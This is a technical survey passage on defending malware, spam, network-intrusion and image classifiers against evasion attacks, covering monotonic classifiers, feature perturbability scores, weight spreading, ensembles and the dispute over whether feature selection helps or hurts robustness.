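The proof depends on the features as well as the classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms are typically not monotonic. PAYL's byte frequencies are an example, since padding a packet with one byte value lowers the frequencies of all the others. A monotonic classifier trained on those frequencies could therefore still be vulnerable to padding, but one trained on raw byte counts would not be. The paper also proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if the features are suitably processed.

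Incer and colleagues kept 8 of 13 feature categories, which left about 100,000 of 200,000 features. For each of five dates, they trained classifiers on 500,000 earlier scans of programs and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware with 0.9% false alarms, while the monotonic classifier with the remaining features detected 61.9% with 1.0%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It reflects both the discarded features and the monotonic constraint, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

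A hybrid recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either the monotonic or the ordinary classifier did. In one configuration it detected 73% of malware with 1% false alarms. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, and an attacker couldn't hide those programs by adding content. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so an attacker could still make those programs evade detection.

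*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so a monitor can stop the program as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold.

### What the guarantee costs against adaptive attackers

Incer and colleagues derived their guarantee from a list of possible changes and didn't attack the classifier. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) attacked both monotonic and ordinary detectors of Android malware. They used 224,965 apps, trained each detector on those from 2021, and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

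Herzog and colleagues simulated attackers who could insert up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps. The weakest chose pieces at random, while the strongest knew the whole model and always added the piece that lowered its score most. The researchers adapted the strongest attack to their own detector, so that the detector wouldn't survive just because the attack suited other designs.

The strongest attack succeeded on at least 95.7% of the malware caught by each existing non-monotonic detector except one, where it succeeded on 64.4%. It never succeeded against a monotonic detector. The proof already guarantees that result for attackers who only add content, so the accuracy lost in exchange for the guarantee is more informative. The table compares F1 scores on unattacked apps. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is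 perfect.

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotonic version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The monotonic decision trees use Incer and colleagues' method. In each of the first three pairs, both classifiers use the same 10,000 features, so these losses come from the constraint alone.

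MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, turns each of an app's features into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the features. An ordinary linear detector or neural network starts by adding up the features' contributions. If a suspicious permission contributes 5 and an attacker adds three harmless libraries that contribute −2 each, the sum falls to −1, whereas MalSets keeps the 5. Taking the largest values isn't sufficient by itself, because a later step could still count a high value in another position as evidence that the app is legitimate. When the final step wasn't monotonic, the strongest attack succeeded 96.5% of the time.

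MalSets also takes the text of each feature as input, so it can use features that never appeared in training. This matters more for a monotonic detector than for an ordinary one. If a legitimate app has every feature of some malware and a few more, a monotonic detector can't flag the malware without flagging the app too. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 features, and 3% when it uses all of them.

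The advantage over an ordinary detector is smaller if human analysts keep labelling the attacks. In another experiment, attacked apps entered the monthly updates. MalSets kept its F1 of 38.4, and its non-monotonic version scored 36.7. When attackers pushed their apps further past the boundary, so that the system was less likely to choose them for labelling, the non-monotonic version fell to 30.3. Some older detectors did far worse, and the linear one fell to zero in both cases.

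### Scores for network features

Network detectors often classify flows, which are summaries of an exchange between two computers, such as how long it lasted and how many bytes each side sent. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) rate how easily an attacker can change each feature of a flow without breaking the connection or the attack. The score is a geometric mean of five numbers,

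$$PS = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5)^{1/5},$$

and runs from 0 (extremely hard to change) to 1 (easy):

- $p_1$ is 0 for addresses, ports, protocols and other properties the connection needs, and 1 for everything else.
- $p_2$ rises from 0.5 for a feature with two possible values to 1 for a feature with 255 or more. It is 0 if the feature never varies.
- $p_3 = 0.5 + 0.5/2^c$, where $c$ is the number of other features strongly correlated with this one.
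- $p_4$ is 0 if the attacker has no access to the feature, as with server replies unrelated to anything the attacker sends. It is 0.5 if the attacker can influence the feature only through several others, and 1 if access is easier.
- $p_5$ is 0.5 if changing the feature means altering the whole flow, as with an average, and 1 otherwise.

For example, an average packet length with hundreds of possible values and two correlated features scores $(1 \times 1 \times 0.625 \times 1 \times 0.5)^{1/5} \approx 0.79$. elShehaby and Matrawy classify a score of 0 as low, 0.87 or more as high, and anything in between as medium.

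The threshold of 0.87 is roughly the fifth root of 0.5, so correlation alone can't take a feature out of the high class, however many other features it is correlated with. This limit is there because an attacker who knows the model well might work around the correlations. Apart from features that never vary, a score of 0 depends entirely on $p_1$ and $p_4$, which are judgements about how networks operate. The formula therefore mostly applies an expert's list consistently.

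In one public dataset, 25 of 47 features scored low and 18 scored high. A neural network trained with only the low-scoring features had an F1 of 95.4, compared with 95.6 for one trained with all 47. The differences were similarly small for the other models and in a second dataset. This suggests that the discarded features were redundant. However, nearly all the F1 scores were above 95 to begin with, and a harder dataset might have revealed a larger loss.

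elShehaby and Matrawy then tested an attack that pads packets with random bytes. Against a linear support vector machine with all the features, it succeeded 22.5% of the time for one common network protocol (TCP) and 39.4% for another (UDP). With only low-scoring features, it never succeeded. Replacing the other features with constants in a detector that had already been trained also stopped the attack, but reduced the support vector machine's F1 from 98.5 to 44.2, because the detector had learned to rely on them.

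The drop to zero is little evidence of how the new detector would perform against an adaptive attacker. Padding changes packet lengths, which the new detector didn't use. elShehaby and Matrawy assume that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses. An attacker who did know would try to change those features instead, and the padding test doesn't measure how hard that would be.

### When a fixed feature moves

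All of these defences depend on a correct list of what the attacker can change, and experts can disagree about that list. elShehaby and Matrawy give a flow's destination address a score of 0, while Incer and colleagues discarded the addresses that malware contacts because attackers can easily move to another server. Both can be right, because an attack on a particular victim has to reach that victim, while malware that reports back to its author can contact any server the author controls. A single list would therefore be wrong for one of these kinds of traffic.

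A feature can also change while the property it is meant to measure stays the same. The PDF attacks that Tong and colleagues studied needed scripts to work, but the detectors only checked for scripts in certain places and in a certain form. Reverse mimicry attacks put JavaScript in parts of the file structure that SL2013 and Hidost didn't use as features, and evaded a substantial share of the classifiers' checks even when the classifiers relied only on conserved features.

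Tong and colleagues also built an attack that exploited a flaw in an implementation of PDFRate. The PDF standard allows more than one way to write the same keyword, but the feature extractor recognised only the usual one. The attack succeeded every time against a classifier that used only conserved features, but only 2% of the time against one that used all the features and had been trained with the conserved ones held fixed. The other features still held evidence of the attack, which is a reason to keep some features that are easier to change.

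Monotonic classifiers have the same weakness. If an attacker hides a suspicious function call from the program that extracts the features, that feature changes from 1 to 0 and the first line of the proof no longer holds. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removing and disguising features is feasible on Android but don't test it. Their zero evasion rate therefore applies only to attackers who add content. They also point out that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, since an attacker who can influence the training data can add malicious features to legitimate samples.

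An attacker may need only a few overlooked features. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an experiment by Sheatsley and others in which changing five randomly selected features fooled intrusion detectors half the time. They object that the experiment altered feature vectors and modelled only some of the constraints on real traffic. Attackers who have to send working packets may be able to change fewer than five features, but that estimate depends on correctly identifying which features they can change.

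## Spreading a decision over redundant features

A defender who doesn't know which features an attacker can change may still be able to make the attacker change a lot of them. If many features carry the same evidence and the classifier uses all of them, changing a few isn't enough to change the classifier's decision.

Suppose a classifier has $d$ features, each equal to +1 if it points to a malicious input and −1 if it points to a legitimate one. The classifier adds up the features and labels the input legitimate if the sum is below zero. A malicious input with every feature at +1 has a sum of $d$, and flipping one feature to −1 lowers the sum by 2. With 100 features, 50 flips bring the sum to zero, so the attacker needs 51.

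The table compares this classifier with one that has a single feature. The ℓ0 row gives the number of flips needed to cross the boundary. In the other rows, features can take any value between −1 and 1, and the entries give the size of the change needed to reach the boundary.

| Cost | 1 feature | 100 features | Cheapest change to the 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 51 | Flip any 51 |
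| ℓ1 | 1 | 100 | Lower the sum by 100 in any way |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 10 | Lower each feature by 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | Lower each feature by 1 |

The extra 99 features make the smallest successful attack 51 times larger in ℓ0, 100 times larger in ℓ1 and 10 times larger in ℓ2. Its ℓ∞ size stays at 1, because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change to any one feature. The attack doesn't grow per feature either, since the average change is 1 for both classifiers and the share of features flipped falls from 100% to 51%. An experiment could therefore find that redundancy helps the defender if it counts changed words, but not if it limits the change to each pixel.

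Real inputs are rarely so one-sided. If only 80 of the 100 features point to a malicious input, the score starts at 60 and 31 flips are enough.

The attacker may also be able to flip several features at once. Suppose the features come in ten groups of ten, and one edit flips a whole group. For example, a detector might compute ten features from the same script, and deleting the script changes them all. Each edit lowers the score by 20, so the attacker needs only six edits. If the defender now adds ten more features computed from that script, the score starts at 110, but deleting the script lowers it by 40 and four more edits are enough, so the attacker needs five edits instead of six. Robustness depends on how many separate actions the attacker needs, and redundant features can lower that number if one action changes them all.

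### Measuring how evenly the weight is spread

Redundant features add little robustness if the classifier gives them little weight. Suppose one of the 100 features has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1. An input with every feature at +1 scores 199, and flipping the heavily weighted feature alone lowers the score to −1.

Learning algorithms tend to produce lopsided weights because they give the most weight to the features that best separate the classes in the training data. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed spreading the weight more evenly, even at some cost in accuracy on unattacked inputs. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure evenness as

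$$E = \frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{d\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty} ,$$

which is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It equals 1 when all weights have the same size and $1/d$ when a single feature has all the weight. In the lopsided example it is $199/(100 \times 100)$, or about 0.02.

In this kind of example, evenness sets a minimum number of flips. An input whose features all point to the malicious class scores $\lVert w\rVert_1$, and each flip lowers the score by at most $2\lVert w\rVert_\infty$. The attacker therefore needs at least $dE/2$ flips to reach the boundary. This minimum is 50 for equal weights and 1 for the lopsided ones.

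The formula divides by $d$, so $E$ is a per-feature measure and can mislead when we compare classifiers with different numbers of features. By this formula, a classifier with 100 features and an evenness of 0.5 requires at least 25 flips. One with 1,000 features and an evenness of 0.1 requires at least 50, although its weights are less even.

The measure also does not account for which changes an attacker can make. Demontis and colleagues found that one PDF detector had less even weights than another but was harder to evade. Their simulated attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, whereas $E$ counts changes in both directions. Work on feature selection has found that even without such restrictions, more even weights do not always make a classifier harder to evade.

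### Averaging classifiers that see different features

One of Kolcz and Teo's methods trains many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. Suppose "lottery" and "winner" usually occur together in spam, and a learning algorithm gives "lottery" a weight of 4 whenever the subset includes it. The algorithm gives "winner" a weight of 3 when the subset includes only that word, and 0 when it includes both. Averaged over the four possible subsets of the two words, "lottery" gets a weight of 2 and "winner" gets 0.75. The result is still a single linear classifier, so it takes no longer to run than one trained on all the features.

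Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, recognised that this is almost the same as an existing technique, the random subspace method. They compared it with bagging, which gives each classifier all the features but a different random sample of the training data. They trained spam filters on 20,000 emails with 20,000 words as features, then tested them on the next 20,000 emails.

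Bagging made both kinds of linear filter tested, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, harder to evade and slightly more accurate on unattacked mail. It made their weights only modestly more even. On a somewhat different scale that also runs from 0 to 1, evenness rose from 0.23 to at most 0.27 for the SVM and from 0.31 to at most 0.35 for logistic regression. Random subspaces never made the SVM harder to evade for a spammer who knew its weights, even when they made those weights slightly more even. They did help against a spammer who chose at random which words to change.

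The spammer's knowledge made a much larger difference. A spammer who knew the weights exactly could reduce the logistic regression filters' performance by about a fifth with fewer than 20 word changes per message. The same reduction took more than 60 changes with a partly scrambled word ranking and more than 400 with a random one.

Biggio and colleagues also studied SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the weighted results of several hundred yes-or-no tests. Its developers adjust the weights by hand because they don't consider the learned ones reliable enough. The hand-set weights had an evenness of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for logistic regression and 0.15 for an SVM. The hand-weighted filter was slightly less accurate on unattacked mail, but much harder for a spammer with perfect knowledge to evade. The learned weights did better against random changes, because a spammer who doesn't know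 which tests matter most will seldom change their results.

Random subspaces raised the SVM's evenness to as much as 0.43 and did as well as the hand-set weights against attacks that changed many tests. Nine of the tests were far more discriminative than the rest, and a random subset of features often omitted some of them, so the learning algorithm had to use others. Bagging barely helped because it always kept all nine.

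Those nine tests all depend on the output of one text classifier inside SpamAssassin. The simulated spammer changed test results directly, and each change counted separately. A real spammer might change several of the nine at once by adding legitimate words, so the number of tests changed may overstate the work a spammer must do.

### Training for the loss of the best features

Averaging spreads weight across features as a side effect. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead trained a classifier to withstand the removal of any $K$ features, which can differ from one input to the next. They define removal as setting a feature to zero.

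Let $y$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Feature $j$ then contributes $y\,w_j x_j$ to the correct decision, and the worst $K$ features to lose are those with the largest contributions. If $s_K$ is the sum of those contributions, the training loss for an input is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y\,(w\cdot x) + s_K\bigr).$$

This is the usual SVM loss, except that it is zero only when an input is still far enough on the correct side of the boundary after losing its $K$ best features.

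For example, suppose five features contribute 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 to the correct decision under one set of weights, and 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 under another. The first set has the higher total, 9 against 8, but removing the feature that contributes most leaves the first with 4 and the second with 6. Training with $K=1$ therefore favors the second set.

Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, using only 50 examples per class, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. Their classifier's error rate rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's. On a public spam dataset with 57 features, their classifier did better even when nothing was deleted, perhaps because the SVM had overfitted the small training set. On one author's mail, with 185 features, it did better until about 20 features were missing, after which both classifiers did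 no better than always guessing the more common class.

These tests deleted features at random, which is easier to withstand than the attack in the training objective. The researchers also chose $K$ for each level of deletion using separate data with the same level, whereas a defender usually won't know how many features an attacker will remove. A more basic limit is that the method models an attack as setting features to zero, which fits a spammer who disguises the word "lottery" but not one who adds legitimate words.

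The method also took a lot of computation to train. Its optimization problem has roughly as many variables as the number of examples times the number of features, while an ordinary SVM's has roughly their sum. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for around a thousand examples and a thousand features, far below the 20,000 emails and 20,000 words that Biggio and colleagues used.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

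A way to control the weights with less computation is to change the regulariser, a penalty on large weights that most learning algorithms already use to avoid overfitting. Demontis, Russu and colleagues build on a theorem by Xu and others about linear SVMs. By this theorem, under mild conditions, training against worst-case changes to the data, limited in total size, is equivalent to ordinary training with a suitable penalty on the weights. How the size of the attacker's changes is measured determines the penalty.

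| Cost that limits the attacker | Penalty on the weights | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$, the largest weight | Many weights of equal size |
| ℓ2 (straight-line distance) | $\lVert w\rVert_2$, the length of the weight vector | The standard SVM |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | $\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights | A few nonzero weights |

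Each penalty is the norm that divides the score in the formula for the smallest change that evades a linear classifier. Spreading the weight is therefore the right defence against an attacker who wants to change few features, but concentrating it is better against one who can change every feature slightly. When changes are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest change that evades the classifier has size $\lvert g\rvert/\lVert w\rVert_1$. A feature that adds little to the score still adds its full weight to the denominator, so it may help the attacker more than the defender.

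Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, apply sparsity to the input as well. Natural images can often be described with a few nonzero values, so they add a step before the classifier that forces each image into such a description. This limits how much a faint change spread over the whole image can affect the score. Their defence is for ℓ∞ attacks, and they tested it on handwritten digits.

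Demontis and colleagues compared weight penalties for spam filters that used 200 words and PDF detectors that used 114 keyword counts. They measured attacks by the number of words or keywords changed, and on both tasks the SVM that penalised the largest weight was the most robust. When they altered images of digits under an ℓ2 limit, the standard SVM was among the harder classifiers to fool.

Equal weights have a practical disadvantage, because the classifier has to store and compute every feature. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise,

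$$(1-\rho)\lVert w\rVert_1 + \rho\lVert w\rVert_\infty ,$$

where raising $\rho$ from 0 towards 1 gives up sparsity in exchange for security against attacks on a few features. In their spam and PDF tests, it set many more weights to zero while keeping a reasonable level of security.

### Bounded weights for Android malware

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied the same reasoning to Drebin, a detector of Android malware. Drebin records whether an app contains certain strings, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contacts. An ordinary linear SVM then weighs these yes-or-no features. The new version, Sec-SVM, trains in the same way but adds a lower and an upper bound on each weight:

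$$w_k^{\mathrm{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\mathrm{ub}} .$$

The bounds limit how much each change can lower the score. If an attacker changes $K$ features, the average drop per change is at most the mean of the $K$ largest absolute weights, which can't exceed the largest one. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the original SVM, 1 in an average of 50 SVMs trained on random subsets of the data and features, and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Lowering the score by 5 would therefore take at least two, five and ten changes respectively.

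The data contained 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps with 10,000 features and set them to flag 1% of legitimate apps. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the others. An attacker with perfect knowledge could reduce the original SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app, but had to change fifteen to reduce Sec-SVM's rate to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5.

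The attacker mostly added features to evade the original SVM, but the best attack on Sec-SVM tended to remove them. Sec-SVM's tuning procedure chose a looser bound for evidence of malware than for evidence of legitimacy, so adding legitimate features lowered the score less than removing suspicious ones. Removal is harder in practice, because hiding a call to a system function can introduce other suspicious calls or break the app.

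Comparing two changes with fifteen assumes that the attacker can change each feature independently. But an attacker can add many features at once by copying a piece of code from a legitimate app, as the simulated attackers in Herzog and colleagues' study did. Fifteen changes could therefore take less work than they seem to if one piece of code supplies them, or more if they require careful removals.

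When Demontis and colleagues simulated mimicry with many changes, the malicious apps' feature vectors became so similar to those of legitimate apps that, in their view, no learning algorithm could separate the two groups well. Spreading the weight across features can't help against an attacker who can make malicious apps look that similar to legitimate ones.

### Ensembles with shared weaknesses

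Averaging linear classifiers produces another linear classifier. Other ensembles keep their members separate and combine their outputs, for example by voting, which is supposed to force an attacker to fool several members. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that there was no clear evidence for this.

Suppose three detectors vote, and an attacker can fool any one of them with five changes. If the three sets of changes don't overlap or interfere, fooling a majority takes ten changes. If the same five changes fool all three, the ensemble is no harder to evade than a single detector. Detectors trained on similar data with the same features often share weaknesses, which is also why an attack on a substitute classifier can work on the real one.

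Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to give a single image classifier the protection of an ensemble. Their system makes copies of an image at several resolutions and adds random noise to them. It feeds the copies to a neural network and reads a separate prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers. Large errors in one or two layers therefore shouldn't be enough to change the result.

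The defense appeared to work against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the published code and tried attacks designed for it. These attacks could change each color value of a pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 (an ℓ∞ limit). The table shows the share of 100 test images that the system still classified correctly, averaged over ten runs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

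| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards changes that would fool the classifier, even though such changes exist nearby. The random noise made the score vary between evaluations, and CrossMax made it even harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers, found changes that fooled this easier version, and applied the same changes to the full system.

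The changes carried over, which suggests that the layers share weaknesses. CrossMax made changes that fool several layers at once harder to find, but didn't eliminate them. The layers are far from independent, since each one works on the output of the layer before it. The ℓ∞ limit also helps the attacker, as in the 100-feature example. It applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker who needs different pixels to fool different layers can change all of them by the full amount.

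Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that could have exposed the problem earlier. They modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, but the original evaluation's attack found one only 60% of the time.

Their own first evaluation had a different error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's image instead of from the original. The final changes could be ten times the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort found the bug, and the percentages in the table come from the corrected evaluation.

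## Whether removing features helps or hurts

Designers often use feature selection, which means removing features, to make a detector faster or to stop the learning algorithm from fitting noise in a small training set. This conflicts with spreading a decision over many redundant features, because feature selection usually removes the redundant ones first.

Two studies disagreed about how removing features affects security. Zhang and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that an attacker may need fewer changes to evade a classifier after ordinary feature selection. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) claimed in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* to "empirically disprove this idea".

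### Choosing features by simulating attacks

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of feature selection without the loss of security. Ordinary selection looks for the subset of features that gives the most accurate classifier. Their method looks for the subset $\theta$ of a given size that maximizes

$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the accuracy on unattacked data, $S$ is the hardness of evasion (the average smallest change that gets a malicious input past the classifier), and $\lambda$ sets how much security counts.

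There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method chooses one step by step. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest total. Backward elimination starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the highest total. At each step, the method divides $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ among the candidates, so that the security term doesn't grow with the number of features.

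For example, suppose adding "lottery" would give a filter 98% accuracy and a hardness of 2 words, while adding "unsubscribe" would give 97% and 4 words. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are $0.98 + 0.5 \times 2/4 = 1.23$ and $0.97 + 0.5 \times 4/4 = 1.47$. Ordinary selection would add "lottery", but this method adds "unsubscribe".

The method is slow because it trains and attacks a classifier for every candidate subset. Choosing 100 words out of 500 by forward selection means evaluating 45,050 subsets. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defender can do this before deploying the filter.

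They first tested forward selection on a public collection of about 75,000 emails from 2007, using a linear SVM and the 500 most informative words. In each of five runs, they trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words per message. Without an attack, the two selection methods did about equally well. Under attack, with each filter set to flag 1% of legitimate mail, the new method always detected significantly more spam, whether it kept 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. But a spammer who knew which words the filter used could still get a message through almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even with only a substitute classifier trained on 500 emails.

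The second test used backward elimination, 114 keyword counts from PDF files, and an SVM with a curved boundary. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but couldn't remove any. The new method again did better in most cases, but the results varied more between runs. Few differences were statistically significant against an attacker with perfect knowledge, but most were significant against an attacker with a substitute classifier when the detector kept 23, 46 or 68 keywords.

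In the PDF test, the method mainly chose keywords that were more frequent in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts. Monotonic classifiers rely on the same reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for such features without simulating attacks. For malware detectors, Bao and colleagues similarly suggest removing only features that indicate harmless behavior.

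#### Even weights as a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between how even a classifier's weights are and how hard it is to evade. Measuring evenness therefore also seems to be a poor substitute for simulating attacks. They suggest that the correlation is weak because evenness depends only on the weights and not on the data.

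Suppose one filter gives every suspicious word a weight of 1, and typical spam scores 2. A spammer can evade it by removing three words. Another filter gives one word a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1, but typical spam scores 20, so the spammer has to remove 18 words. The second filter's weights are less even, but it is much harder to evade.

Large differences in evenness may still matter despite the near-zero correlation, as they seemed to for SpamAssassin's hand-set weights. If the 200 classifiers had similar evenness, other differences between them could easily have hidden its effect.

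### Lasso and distance per feature

In both of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the same number of features, so total cost and cost per feature would rank the methods the same way. They disagree with Bao and colleagues about what happens when the number of features changes.

Bao and colleagues used Lasso, which selects features during training by adding the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the loss. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more weights to zero. If "lottery" and "winner" carry nearly the same information, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, whereas the standard SVM penalty spreads the weight across both.

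To compare classifiers with different numbers of features, they divide the smallest successful change under each ℓp cost by the largest change possible. With $d$ features that range from 0 to 1, this gives

$$\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p}{d^{1/p}} .$$

These are the same per-feature measures of change as before, so the ℓ∞ measure isn't scaled. Bao and colleagues argue that the same total change is proportionally larger when there are fewer features, and so may be easier to notice.

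The experiments used logistic regression classifiers to tell handwritten sevens from nines (784 pixels), ransomware from harmless programs (232 features) and malicious PDFs from legitimate ones (114 keywords). The table shows how the average effort needed to evade the digit classifier changed when Lasso reduced its inputs from 784 pixels to 10.

| Cost | Total | Scaled by number of features |
|---|---|---|
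| ℓ1 | Fell to a third | Rose 4 times |
| ℓ2 | Fell | Rose 7 times |
| ℓ∞ | Rose 10 times | Rose 10 times |

The two ℓ1 figures don't fit the formula. If the total falls to a third and the number of features falls from 784 to 10, the scaled cost should rise about 26 times. Either way, the total cost falls while the scaled cost rises, so the columns still conflict. By total ℓ1 cost, Bao and colleagues' experiment supports the warning they set out to disprove.

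#### Why both results are possible

The formulas for linear classifiers explain this pattern. In the earlier example, the weights are $(4, 2, 2, 1)$ and a malicious input scores 18. If the defender removes the last two features, which together contributed 3 to the score, and leaves the other weights unchanged, the score falls to 15.

| Cost | Total: 4 features | Total: 2 features | Scaled: 4 features | Scaled: 2 features |
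|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| ℓ2 | 3.6 | 3.35 | 1.80 | 2.37 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The size of the change an attacker needs to make is the score divided by a norm of the weights, so removing features increases it only if the norm falls by a larger proportion than the score. Here the score falls by a sixth. The largest weight, which is the norm used for ℓ1 attacks, stays the same, so those attacks need a smaller change. The sum of the weights, which is the norm used for ℓ∞ attacks, falls by a third, so those attacks need a larger change. Removing lightly weighted features therefore tends to help an attacker who changes a few features a lot and hinder one who changes every feature a little. This agrees with the theorem that Lasso's penalty corresponds to attacks with an ℓ∞ limit.

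#### Which cost fits which attacker

The total amount of change is a suitable measure of an attack on a spam filter, because readers notice the changed words no matter how many other words the filter checks. It also suits malware, although one edit may change several features. A victim who opens a PDF doesn't see which keywords the attacker added or what share of the detector's keywords they make up. The attacker cares whether the file still works and how much effort the edits take.

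The per-feature measure is most defensible for images, but even there Bao and colleagues divide by the wrong number, because a person still sees all 784 pixels when the classifier uses only 10. Dividing the ℓ1 size of the required change by 784 both before and after feature selection leaves the change needed to fool the smaller classifier a third as large. The tenfold rise in the required ℓ∞ change is a real gain if the attacker has to keep the change to every pixel faint. The divisor should change when comparing images of different resolutions, because the pictures themselves have different numbers of pixels.

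Scaled cost can also change while the classifier's behavior stays the same. Adding 1,000 features with zero weight to a classifier with 100 features doesn't change any decision or attack, but it divides the ℓ1 cost per feature by 11.

#### Whether attacks become easier to detect

To defend their measure, Bao and colleagues used a statistical test, the maximum mean discrepancy, to calculate how far apart the sets of attacked and unattacked inputs were. The discrepancy grew as they removed features, which they took as proof that attacks on smaller classifiers are easier to detect.

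However, the discrepancy between two sets of unattacked digits grew at about the same rate, so the ratio of the two discrepancies stayed roughly constant. Because a detector has to distinguish attacks from this ordinary variation, the growing absolute discrepancy is weak evidence that detection becomes easier.

The test can also fail against a stronger attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used a standard version of it to compare altered images with originals. It didn't detect the alterations in 100 images of digits or in 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They attacked neural networks that used every pixel, so the test may still work for small linear classifiers, but a defender can't assume that it will.

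#### The accuracy lost

Bao and colleagues average the three scaled costs into one security score so they can weigh security against accuracy. With 10 features instead of all of them, the score was about 5 times higher for digits and 3.5 times higher for ransomware, while accuracy fell by about 4.5% and 6%, respectively. Accuracy fell less when selection was less severe. With 100 pixels, the digit classifier's score doubled and its accuracy fell by about 1.5%. On PDFs, 10 keywords raised the score by about 70% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3%.

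The score favors small classifiers. When attacks are as small as possible, the scaled ℓ∞ distance is always at least as large as the other two, so it has the most influence on the average, and it also improves most when features are removed. Accuracy may also understate how much is lost by removing features, since a security detector usually has to keep its false alarms very low, and Bao and colleagues didn't compare detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. Monotonic detectors can lose much more, since they need many features to tell malware from legitimate apps, as Herzog and colleagues found.

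### Swapping a selected word for an unselected one

Both sides of this dispute measure changes to the features that remain, but an attacker may also be able to use the features that the defender removed. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies attackers who replace a feature with an equivalent one, such as "money" with "cash", or with a misspelling.

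Suppose a spam filter gives "money" a weight of 3 and "cash" a weight of 2. A spammer can replace "money" with "cash" without changing the message's meaning, but this lowers the score by only 1. If feature selection drops "cash" because it adds little information beyond "money", the same replacement lowers the score by 3.

Bao and colleagues distinguish choosing what to measure from later selecting among those measurements. They expect features removed in the second step to be of little use to an attacker, because selection removes only what is unimportant or redundant for the classifier. But a redundant feature can still be useful to an attacker. "Cash" means nearly the same as "money", so it adds little information for a spam filter, but a spammer can use it to replace "money".

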